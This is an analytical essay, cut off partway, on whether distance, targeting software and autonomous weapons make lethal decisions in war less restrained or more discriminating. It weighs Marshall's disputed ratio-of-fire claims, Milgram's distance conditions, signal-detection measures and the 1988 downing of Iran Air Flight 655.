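# Does removing human friction from lethal decisions reduce restraint or improve discrimination?

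## What human friction is and how its removal could be measured

Human friction is anything human that slows or can stop a decision to kill: fear, pity, fatigue, doubt, the sight of the victim, the need for a second person's consent. Long-range weapons, armed drones, software that proposes targets, and weapons that pick their own each remove some of it. Soldiers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this makes killing in war more or less careful. Their evidence ranges from wartime interviews of the 1940s to AI-assisted targeting in Iran in 2026.

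One side holds that removing friction removes restraint. Restraint here means holding fire when one could shoot, whether because of compassion, law, orders or doubt. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, argued in *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) that restraint is a human quality that lets people decide against force even where it would be lawful, and that removing human agency from the decision removes that possibility. *Crimes of Dispassion* places autonomous weapons in a longer history of systematic killing and argues that they reproduce conditions under which moral restraint erodes. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) that such machines can only dehumanise the battlefield further.

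The other side argues that friction comes with panic, rage and exhaustion, and that removing them together improves discrimination, the ability to tell lawful targets from civilians, surrendering or wounded fighters, and friendly forces. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made an early case for machines without emotions. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never acts in anger, and that no such soldier exists. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. If those figures are roughly right, pity could have saved few of these people, because whoever fired mistook them for enemies.

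### Where friction comes from and what removes it

According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence analysis outlet, fear, fatigue, stress and hesitation have long disrupted battle plans, and machines are immune to them. All four are a hindrance to planners, but some of them protect the person being targeted.

People usually think of emotion as the source of friction, but it can prompt killing as well as restrain it. Fear can make a soldier take cover instead of firing, or it can make him fire at a shape in a doorway. Anger and the wish for revenge hasten killing, so they are not friction, but a technology that takes the soldier out of danger or out of the decision removes them along with pity. Much of the dispute is about whether the emotions that restrained soldiers had more effect than the ones that drove them to kill.

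Perception is a separate source of friction. Seeing a victim may arouse pity, but it also provides information, such as whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake and whether he is raising his hands. A bombardier at 25,000 feet loses both the pity and the information. Effort also slows killing, because finding and checking targets is tiring and staff can study only so many people in a day. Time allows for second thoughts and new information. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests large language models (the technology behind chatbots) on military decisions, warns that planning software built on them may speed up decisions until there is little time to deliberate. Other people add friction too, since a commander may have to approve a strike, a legal adviser may object, and the person told to fire may refuse. Heller accepts that soldiers can disobey an unlawful order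 but thinks they are far more likely to carry it out.

Technology removes these sources in different combinations. Distance usually puts the killer out of the victim's reach, which removes danger, and in most cases it also removes the sight of what the weapon does. Mediation means seeing and acting on a target through screens, sensors or other people. It often accompanies distance, but it can restore the sight of the victim. An artillery crew may never see the people it shells, while a drone operator on another continent watches them on video.

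A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or checks targets while a person approves the attack. Militaries have used such software since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Early versions relied on complex decision trees, and newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. The paper places them in the "OODA loop" of the American colonel John Boyd, who divided a decision into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software mainly supports the first two steps. It saves time and effort, but a confident recommendation may also lead a person to drop a doubt they should have kept.

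The person who approves can then go wrong in two ways. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, treats both as risks of bringing AI into decisions on the use of force. A measure that reduces one, such as telling staff to distrust the software, can make the other worse.

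An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set it off. Landmines fit this description, so AI is not required. Human friction remains when a person decides whether to switch the weapon on, but not at the moment of the strike.

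*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, describes a scale from decision support, where a person accepts or rejects options, to autonomy, where the system acts without anyone authorising it in real time. The study adds that time pressure may make human oversight more formal than meaningful. An officer who approves every proposal at a glance is still legally the decision-maker but adds very little friction.

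For this reason, evidence about one way of removing friction may not hold for another. If an experiment showed that people harm a distant victim more readily, we still would not know how an analyst in a quiet office treats a list of names produced by software. A low error rate in a weapon that shoots down missiles at sea would be almost no guide to the error rate of a weapon that looks for fighters in a town.

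### What the law asks of an attacker

In international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, discrimination is called distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering are *hors de combat*, out of the fight, and nobody may attack them. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person must be presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt.

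A person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC contrasts a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender with one about to shoulder a weapon and fire; the two movements may produce similar sensor readings. Sharkey makes a related point about the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. The Harpy can check a radar signal against a database of friendly ones, but it cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school. A machine can therefore classify signals accurately and still fail to make the distinctions the law requires.

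Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Sharkey splits this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition that does the least damage, and software already helps with it. Near a school with 200 children, for example, a better choice of bomb might kill 50 of them rather than all. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike there at all, which Sharkey regards as a qualitative human judgement.

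Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take before and during an attack. They include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that minimise harm to civilians, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. In effect, this rule makes some friction a duty, because checking a target takes time and calling off an attack requires someone able to do it. The ICRC concludes that the rule may oblige a commander to choose another feasible weapon over an autonomous one if it would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm.

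None of these rules requires mercy toward a lawful target. Heller retells a case from the philosopher Michael Walzer, in which British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War spotted a German soldier strolling in the open, absorbed in the spring weather. They could lawfully have shot him, but they frightened him off instead. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. The soldiers showed restraint, but discrimination was not at issue because they knew he was an enemy soldier.

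### Sensitivity, threshold and volume

Signal detection theory, which grew out of the study of the senses, gives psychologists a standard way to separate restraint from discrimination. *Beyond detection rate*, an article on sustained attention, gives a short introduction. An observer has to decide whether a signal is present, using evidence that varies along a single scale. Signals tend to produce stronger evidence than noise, but the two distributions overlap, so some noise produces stronger evidence than some signals. The observer sets a criterion on the scale and answers "yes" to everything above it.

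Put a combatant in place of the signal, a civilian in place of the noise, and shooting in place of "yes". The hit rate is then the share of combatants whom the shooter strikes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of civilians whom the shooter strikes. Two formulas turn these rates into separate measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two distributions. It measures sensitivity, which is how well a person or machine separates targets from non-targets, regardless of readiness to shoot. A d′ of 0 is guesswork and a d′ of 3 is close to perfect. The second measure, c, describes the threshold,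 which is how much evidence the shooter requires before firing. It is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the distributions, positive when the shooter leans toward holding fire and negative when the shooter leans toward firing. Both formulas assume bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, an assumption that may not hold on real battlefields.

A new technology can reduce restraint (a lower decision criterion, c) and also improve discrimination (a higher sensitivity, d′), in which case both sides of the dispute are right.

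Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, applied these measures to 79 American soldiers. In a virtual-reality scene, figures in camouflage walked toward each soldier, who had to shoot enemies and let friendly troops pass. On one day a mistake brought an electric shock from a belt, and on the other only a vibration. The soldiers shot 11 to 12 per cent of the friendly figures when the camouflage patterns were clear, and 27 to 29 per cent when the researchers blended the enemy and friendly patterns. Blending the patterns also lowered the soldiers' sensitivity (d′) and made them readier to shoot (c). The threat of a shock had no statistically significant effect on d′ or c.

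That result is weak evidence that fear does not matter. The shocks raised the soldiers' heart rates during the shooting task but not their reported anxiety, and each session had only 15 shooting decisions. Cantelon and colleagues note that earlier experiments found the opposite, with soldiers under threat of shock hitting more enemies and more friends. A lower threshold for shooting would produce both increases, which suggests that removing fear could sometimes increase restraint.

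A third quantity, volume, is the number of people or objects considered for attack in a given time. An example shows why it matters to keep the measures separate. Suppose a force considers 100 people, of whom 10 are combatants and 90 are civilians.

| Invented case | People considered | Combatants struck | Civilians struck | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 8 (80%) | 9 (10%) | 2.12 | 0.22 |
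| Same sensitivity, lower threshold | 100 | 9 (90%) | 18 (20%) | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Higher sensitivity | 100 | 9 (90%) | 4.5 (5%) | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Higher sensitivity, ten times the volume | 1,000 | 90 (90%) | 45 (5%) | 2.93 | 0.18 |

(Half a civilian is an average over many repetitions.) Lowering the threshold strikes one more combatant but also nine more civilians, because civilians are so much more numerous. Raising sensitivity strikes the same additional combatant and halves the number of civilians struck. If the operators of the more sensitive system then lowered its threshold until it struck 20 per cent of civilians, it would strike about 98 per cent of combatants and 18 civilians. That is twice the baseline number of civilians, even though the system is better at telling them from combatants.

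In the last row, the error rate is still half the baseline's, but the number of civilians struck rises from 9 to 45. The more accurate system strikes more civilians than the baseline once it is applied to more than 200 people. Militaries want autonomy partly because it allows them to operate at this scale. The ICRC lists among autonomy's expected benefits that forces could field more unmanned weapons with fewer people, since no operator has to attend to each strike.

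### What a fair comparison needs

The methods have to be compared on the same mission, and the example shows why this is hard. To strike 90 combatants by the baseline method, the force would have to consider 1,125 people, and it would also strike about 101 civilians. The sharper system's 45 is a large improvement on that figure but much worse than the original 9. The right comparison depends on what the force would otherwise have done. It is with 101 if the force would have fought the whole campaign anyway, and with 9 if it would have stopped after considering 100 people because it lacked analysts. The same problem arises when governments decide whether to fight. Heller considers the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons to be that they make war easier to start by sparing a state's own soldiers, and would make it easier still by sparing civilians.

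The groups being compared also have to work under the same rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when and against whom its members may use force. If drone crews work under stricter rules than infantry, a lower civilian toll from drones may be due to the rules rather than the distance.

The choice of whom to compare also matters. Heller wants the baseline to be real soldiers, with their biases and tempers. The ICRC objects to comparing humans with machines at all, since a person launches the weapon in either case. It would instead compare people attacking targets they have chosen with people using weapons whose specific targets they have not chosen. A study could meet both demands by comparing real people using each kind of weapon and judging the machines by their performance in the field, which seldom matches their makers' descriptions.

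The last figure needed is the number of people wrongly hit, and nearly everything else depends on it. Somebody has to establish who the dead were without relying on the judgement that led to their being killed. Otherwise, a force that records every man it kills as a combatant will report almost no false alarms. Civilians killed beside a lawful target need to be counted separately, because their deaths raise a question of proportionality and are not reflected in d′. Mercy also distorts the figures, because these formulas count the German soldier at Anzio as a miss, just as if the British had failed to recognise him.

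Even an accurate casualty count cannot by itself distinguish better discrimination from greater restraint. Both formulas also require the number of people the shooter considered and spared, which armies seldom publish. In the baseline case, 53 per cent of those struck are civilians, and higher sensitivity lowers that share to a third. But the baseline force could reach the same third by requiring more evidence before it strikes, in which case it would strike about six combatants and three civilians.

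Laboratories can record every decision, but their small samples create a different problem. A false-alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so researchers set a floor. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, which used a shooting task with armed and unarmed figures, set the floor at 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of unarmed trials. A participant who shoots none of 20 unarmed figures is therefore given a false-alarm rate of 1/21, or nearly 5 per cent.

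## Whether distance makes killing easier, from 1947 to the laboratory studies

The belief that most soldiers shrink from killing owes much to S.L.A. Marshall, a Detroit journalist who became a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall wrote that in an average engagement no more than 15 per cent of the men had fired any weapon at enemy positions or people. In the most aggressive companies, the figure was 25 per cent. Marshall's figures, if accurate, are a rare count of soldiers who could have fired but did not.

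According to *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (American Heritage, 1989), Marshall gave several explanations for why soldiers did not fire, some of which contradict each other. He thought that fear brings inertia and that in any workplace a minority does most of the work. He also wrote that a civilised upbringing leaves a soldier with a fear of aggression that he hardly notices but that stops him from firing. None of these explanations depends on how far away the enemy is. Later writers introduced the link with distance when they took Marshall's figure as proof that people have a deep resistance to killing and asked what weakens it.

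### Marshall's missing data

Marshall said the figure came from group interviews. On the Pacific atoll of Makin in November 1943, he gathered the survivors of a confused night battle and questioned them together for four days until their accounts agreed. He claimed to have interviewed rifle companies across Europe in the same way. He gave the number of companies as about 400 in *Men Against Fire*, 603 in later lectures, and more than 500 in 1957.

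Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Germany, thought Marshall's claim absurd. He took his doubts to Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, who searched for Marshall's data and published his findings in December 1988. Marshall's own standard was two to four days of interviews for each company. By Spiller's most generous calculation, interviewing 400 companies would have taken him until October or November 1946, about the time he was writing the book. Spiller found no trace of the necessary statistics in Marshall's letters or surviving notebooks. John Westover, the assistant who travelled with Marshall, could not remember him ever asking about men who failed to fire. American Heritage reports that Spiller concluded the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention".

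A later witness supports most of this. *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) reports an interview with Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to the front in Korea in 1953. Brennan watched him sit in bunkers with about half a dozen tired enlisted men for an hour or two, asking where they had been and what they had seen, and occasionally taking notes on a steno pad. Marshall did not press the question of who had fired when it came up. When Brennan asked whether the percentages in Marshall's book were supportable, Marshall assured him that they were, but Brennan could not recall a definite answer about how Marshall had reached them. Chambers thinks the figure was "probably a guess", chosen because the argument needed a dramatic statistic.

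*U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*, a letter in American Heritage from Marshall's personal assistant in Europe, evidently Westover, defends him. The assistant put the number of wartime interviews at perhaps a hundred and agreed that Marshall had tried to quantify something he could not. But he insisted that the two had discussed the ratio from their first meeting, and he too believed a large share of American soldiers were not aggressive. He had seen men skulk, or move only under direct orders. He added that asking soldiers outright who had fired would have produced answers about as accurate as asking schoolchildren who had brushed their teeth. The letter supports the claim only as the impression of two experienced observers, and it gives no reason to prefer 15 per cent to 40 or 70.

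Records from other armies do not show the same problem. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, compared the claim with Canadian files from the same theatres of war. British and Canadian weapons staffs studied how more than 100 rifle companies used their weapons in north-west Europe between June 1944 and May 1945, and do not appear to have found widespread failure to fire. Engen also read 161 questionnaires completed by Canadian infantry officers within weeks of combat. According to *Against A Noble Lie*, Book and Sword's review of his book, no officer complained that his men fired too little. Officers may not have known what every rifleman was doing, but they complained freely about wasted ammunition. Engen also found some American reports, independent of Marshall, that treated non-firing as a problem, so Marshall may have noticed a real problem in certain units.

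Even an accurate ratio would not have shown a resistance to killing. Marshall could have met most companies only once, after a single action, so he could not know whether the same men held back every time. Engen lists many reasons a soldier might not fire. He may be frightened, exhausted or shirking, he may see nobody to shoot at, or he may prefer not to provoke the enemy on a quiet stretch of front. He may also be obeying orders. Canadian instructors taught men to wait until the enemy was close, because early fire wasted ammunition and gave away their position. Waiting on orders is a kind of restraint, but its purpose is to kill more of the enemy once they are close.

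Marshall's ratio also included fire at positions as well as at people, so it measures how many men took part in a battle and gives no information about their threshold. It doesn't measure their sensitivity either, because nobody recorded whether those who fired were firing at the right people.

The best evidence about errors from this period points away from Marshall's thesis. The Army's history of Makin, which drew on his manuscript, describes "trigger-happy" men shooting aimlessly. Just after daylight an engineer ran along the shore shouting that there were 150 Japanese in the trees, and men began firing at bushes and trees all around. He then admitted that he had only heard firing, but shouted orders failed to stop the shooting. Samuel Stouffer's wartime survey of American soldiers, which Engen cites, found that among inexperienced replacements, shooting before they could see a target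 was a more common fault than freezing or lacking aggression. Stouffer attributed it to anxiety. In these cases, fear made soldiers more ready to shoot and worse at choosing targets.

### Grossman's theory of distance

Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, used Marshall's figures as the historical foundation of *On Killing* (1995). He argues that most people have a powerful resistance to killing other people, but that good conditioning can overcome it and raise the share of soldiers who fire to almost 100 per cent. He also argues that distance weakens this resistance, which is strongest for those who kill with a knife or bare hands and weakest for those who drop bombs or fire artillery.

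The blog Isegoria reproduces part of Grossman's case. Grossman compares distance in battle with the barrier that the psychologist Stanley Milgram placed between participants and the person they thought they were shocking. He also cites the military historian John Keegan, who noted that edged weapons caused only a fraction of one per cent of the wounds at the Battle of the Somme. The Somme figure is weak support because shells and machine guns hit most attackers long before they came within reach of a bayonet, and a man facing a bayonet could often run or surrender. We therefore can't infer from the rarity of such wounds how many soldiers had the chance to inflict them and declined.

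The Korean War figures are also inconclusive. Marshall reported that 55 per cent of men fired there, and Grossman's readers often take the rise as proof that better training had worn down the resistance to killing. Chambers notes that the historian Kelly Jordan accepts Marshall's figure but attributes it to smaller squads and more automatic weapons. Engen (2012), in *Killing for their Country*, goes further and argues that the theory of an innate resistance has little support in evolutionary biology or psychology, and little in military history without Marshall's numbers.

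Close-range massacres are harder for the theory to explain. German SS and police units shot well over a million Jews in the Second World War, many of them at the edge of a pit. American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, and in Rwanda in 1994 killers used machetes on people they knew. Closeness did have some effect on the killers, and the SS turned to gas vans partly because it was concerned about the strain on the men doing the shooting. But the shootings continued on an enormous scale, so whatever resistance these men felt was not enough to protect the victims.

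The sociologist Randall Collins offers an explanation that fits this record better. Collins (2009) argues in *Micro and Macro Causes of Violence* that the dominant emotion in face-to-face conflict is a mixture of tension and fear, which he calls confrontational tension. People bluster and threaten, but when it is time to fight, their faces show fear and most quarrels end there. If they do fight, they fight badly. Isegoria quotes Collins's observation that soldiers and police officers who shoot well on a range often miss a live person. According to a passage reproduced in *Randall Collins on Sex and Violence* (Hely, 2024), shootings at less than two metres are extremely inaccurate.

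On this view, violence succeeds when people find a way around the tension. In *Violence*, Collins says these ways include attacking the weak, staging fights before an audience, and clandestine killing. A terrified prisoner or an unarmed villager does not confront his killer as an armed opponent does, so the killer has less tension to overcome.

Grossman and Collins would both expect a soldier to find it easier to fire at an armed enemy from far away. Grossman would also expect strong resistance to killing helpless victims at close range, while Collins would expect rather little, which is closer to what happened at My Lai. If Collins is right, distance mostly removes a fear that protects opponents who can fight back, and civilians and prisoners never had much of that protection. His evidence is not wholly independent of Grossman's, because he too cites Marshall's finding that only 15 to 25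 per cent of infantrymen fired, according to Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine.

Missing at two metres is also a different failure from shooting the wrong person. A policeman who fires at an armed robber and misses has identified his target correctly. Collins says that confrontational tension distorts perception, which suggests it could impair discrimination too. But a count of missed shots cannot measure that distortion without a record of whom the shooter meant to hit.

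### Milgram's four distances

Battle records mix too many causes to isolate the effect of distance, but an experiment can change the distance while holding other things steady. Milgram came closest to doing this at Yale University in the early 1960s. Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority* traces his interest to the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who said he had only followed orders.

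In Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told a volunteer "teacher" to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each mistake, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied the distance between teacher and learner, with 40 volunteers at each distance, and recorded how many continued to 450 volts.

| Condition | What the teacher saw, heard or did | Obeyed to 450 volts |
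|---|---|---|
| Remote | Learner in another room; no voice, only pounding on the wall | 65% (26 people) |
| Voice feedback | Learner in another room; protests audible | 62.5% (25) |
| Proximity | Learner in the same room | 40% (16) |
| Touch-proximity | Teacher had to force the learner's hand onto a plate | 30% (12) |

Miller (2014), who reports the same results as rates of defiance, compares the pattern with war, where launching a chemical strike on a village hundreds of miles away is easier than running a man through with a sword. The data support a narrower conclusion. Hearing the learner's protests changed the result by one person in 40, and bringing him into the room changed it by nine, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce in groups of this size. The difference between the extremes, 26 people against 12, is much harder to attribute to chance. The results don't show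 what happens at hundreds of miles, because the learner was never farther away than the next room.

Milgram's method also weakens the comparison. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority* says he did not randomly assign people to the conditions, and for that reason calls the work a set of demonstrations rather than experiments. Different kinds of volunteer may therefore have ended up in different conditions. Psychologists have also long argued about whether everyone believed the shocks were real. A teacher who suspected a trick could obey without thinking he was hurting anyone. That suspicion may have been easier to keep up when the learner was out of sight, so distance may have increased obedience partly by making the shocks less believable.

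Researchers also dispute whose closeness mattered. A team at SWPS University in Poland re-examined Milgram's experiments and found that obedience rose when the experimenter was nearby and fell when the learner was nearby, according to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024). When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of the volunteers obeyed to the end. On this evidence, being close to a commander and being far from a victim would both push a soldier toward obeying. A soldier alone in the field with a bad radio might be harder to command, whatever the distance to the enemy.

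In pooled data from 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, the learner's proximity was still one of the features that predicted obedience. The studies therefore give reasonable evidence that a victim's presence makes people less willing to hurt him under orders. They did not measure sensitivity, or a threshold in the exact sense, because the teachers knew that the learner was an innocent volunteer. The teachers had no uncertain evidence to weigh and did not have to distinguish a person they should shock from one they should spare.

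Milgram's results apply only partly to soldiers. Like his volunteers, soldiers act under authority, and they are sometimes ordered to kill people who are plainly harmless. But a trained soldier who fires at an armed enemy usually believes that the act is lawful and protects his comrades. Milgram's volunteers had no such reason to continue, and the learner posed no danger to them.

### Pushing, shooting and remote killing

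Later experimenters tried to find out which part of closeness matters. A person who pushes someone to his death touches him, stands near him and uses muscular effort. To separate these factors, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, asked people to judge versions of a moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sends one man off a footbridge into its path. Depending on the version, the rescuer pushes the man by hand, pushes him with a pole, or drops him through a trapdoor with a switch.

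They isolated personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. It influenced moral judgement independently of physical contact and distance. In a second pair of experiments, its effect depended entirely on intention. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, students judged the killer most harshly when he used personal force on purpose. They judged him less harshly if he knocked the man off the bridge by accident while running for a switch, or killed him by diverting the trolley.

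This result fits poorly with the theory that killing gets gradually easier as distance increases. A bayonet involves personal force, but a rifle does not, even at arm's length, because the explosion in the cartridge drives the bullet. By this measure, a pistol fired across a table is in the same category as a missile fired from another continent. Personal force might help explain why stabbing feels different from shooting, but most soldiers were already using guns long before drones existed.

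Greene's participants also judged an imaginary act, and what people call acceptable may differ from what they would do. The story left no doubt about who would die and who would be saved, so their answers do not measure threshold or sensitivity. The victim was an innocent bystander, so the judgements apply more naturally to civilians whom an attacker expects to kill in a strike than to enemy soldiers.

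Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), looked for bodily signs of resistance to violence by measuring peripheral vasoconstriction, the narrowing of small blood vessels that accompanies stress. People whose vessels reacted more strongly were less willing to endorse harm in a moral dilemma. Participants then carried out pretend acts of violence that they knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun into the experimenter's face. Performing these acts narrowed the vessels more than watching someone else perform them or performing nonviolent actions that took the same physical effort.

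An aversion to killing could come from imagining the victim's pain or from the act itself, including the feel of the gun and the sight of the victim's face. The victim felt no pain in these pretend acts, yet participants reacted most strongly when they performed the acts themselves rather than watching them. If the act is a source of reluctance, a video feed that shows the victim clearly may not restore all the reluctance that distance removed, because a person who clicks a mouse would see the consequences without performing anything that resembles violence. This is an inference, since Cushman and colleagues did not compare a gun with a mouse.

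Shooting a gun was among the acts that set off the reaction, which also complicates the account based on personal force. People may learn to associate particular movements with harm, whether or not their muscles supply the force. In that case, the practice of firing thousands of rounds at human-shaped targets in military training could weaken a recruit's reaction. The experiment recorded a reaction in participants' blood vessels, but they still performed the acts, so it did not establish how strong such a reaction must be to stop someone. It also could not measure errors, because participants had no targets to identify.

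Rutchick and colleagues (2017) replaced pretend killing with killing that participants believed was real. They asked people to put ladybugs into a machine that appeared to kill them, though the insects survived. Some participants were in the same room as the machine, while others operated it remotely and believed it was either in another room or in another state. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, those in the same room put fewer ladybugs into it. Participants who believed the machine was in another state did not put in significantly more than those who believed it was in another room.

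Rutchick's team took this to mean that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. But the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of extra distance, so the insignificant difference does not prove that extra distance is irrelevant. Still, the finding agrees with Milgram's results, in which the largest change came when the victim entered the room. Neither experiment supports the smooth decline in resistance that Grossman describes.

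The researchers called their result the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing, more than twenty years after Grossman published his theory. Killing a ladybug is very different from killing a person, and the participants had no enemy, no military orders and nothing to fear. The number of insects killed measures participants' willingness to kill. It doesn't measure how much evidence they needed before killing, because they knew what the insects were and the task included no protected insects they could kill by mistake.

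### Willingness without a measure of error

Together, the experiments make it likely that people are less willing to harm a victim in the same room, at least when he is innocent and poses no threat. They give much less reason to think that a soldier is more willing to kill from 1,000 miles away than from 10. For trained soldiers facing armed enemies, the direct evidence is still mostly the disputed record of who fired in 1944. Drone crews are also an important case because they see their victims in detail from a great distance, a combination none of these experiments tested.

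The experiments could not measure targeting errors, because participants had no way to choose the wrong target. The hypothetical baseline force struck 8 of 10 combatants and 9 of 90 civilians, with a d′ of 2.12. If distance hid people's hands and faces and cut d′ to 1.5, the force would strike about 23 civilians while still striking 8 combatants. If being out of danger instead steadied the shooters and raised d′ to 2.5, they would strike about 4 civilians and the same number of combatants. Measuring the shooters' willingness to kill combatants would not reveal this difference, because they strike 8 combatants in every case.

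Greater willingness to kill could increase civilian deaths if distance made shooters accept weaker evidence. It could also leave civilian deaths unchanged if shooters fired more readily only at people they had correctly identified. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment would have to show participants both armed and unarmed people, near and far, and record whom they shot. Neither Milgram's experiment nor Rutchick's could do this, because the only available victims were an innocent man in the first and ladybugs in the second.

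## Errors by crews and by machines in air defence, 1988 to 2003

Air-defence crews have to make the judgement that those experiments left out. They must decide within minutes whether a symbol on a screen is an enemy, often while in danger themselves. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In both cases, investigators could compare what the machines recorded with what the people did.

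### Iran Air Flight 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays built to track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), reconstructs the last seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and testimony.

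By the morning of 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes had several reasons to expect an air attack. Iraq had hit the USS Stark by mistake the year before, and American captains had since received clearer authority to fire first in self-defence. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Ships had standing orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". At 06:43 GMT the Vincennes, which had not been in combat before, opened fire on Iranian gunboats, and it entered Iranian waters during the fight.

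Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. The airliner's transponder, a radio that sends a code when it receives a query signal, sent code 6760 in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. An operator gave the aircraft the standard "unknown assumed enemy" label. The crew began sending radio warnings at 06:49 and got no answer.

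At about 06:50 the sailor supervising identification saw another code on his console, 1100 in Mode II, which is a military mode. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that tag on the large screens in front of the captain, William Rogers. A minute later an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this.

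Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals he expected from an attacker. At about 15 miles, the petty officer who relayed tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. The missiles hit 38 seconds later and killed all 290 people on board.

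The airliner had been climbing the whole time.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the Aegis data | Altitude a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 miles (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

The right-hand column comes from the crew's memory, because the ship's recorder did not tape the internal circuit they used for most of these reports. Some of the memories may have formed later. Fogarty traced one sailor's figure of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when it was falling into the sea. Another sailor said of the same number, "I haven't been able to get out of my mind".

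### What Aegis recorded

Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian, though people sometimes say that it did and that the crew ignored it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The computer showed the label "F-14" because the crew had entered it.

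The tapes recorded a steady climb, a speed of about 380 knots and a Mode III code, but no Mode II code. This fitted an airliner but did not rule out a fighter, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and flew along commercial routes. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

Altitude data were hard to see because the large screens could not show them, so someone had to read the altitude from a small display and say it aloud. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had such a display directly in front of him but did not check it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

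### Scenario fulfilment and its rivals

The F-14 code was probably a real signal, but the supervisor attached it to the wrong aircraft. To question a transponder, he had to set a range gate, an electronic window that accepts replies only from a chosen distance. He set it near the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The design made the mistake easy because the gate did not follow an aircraft when an operator selected it.

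The errors in altitude were harder to explain. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested scenario fulfilment, in which a person interprets new information to fit the attack he already expects. The petty officer was certain that the aircraft was an F-14. It was flying toward the ship and ignoring warnings, and an attacker might dive next. On this account, he unconsciously distorted the altitude figures to fit that expectation. He also thought the officer above him was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead, and others accepted what he said.

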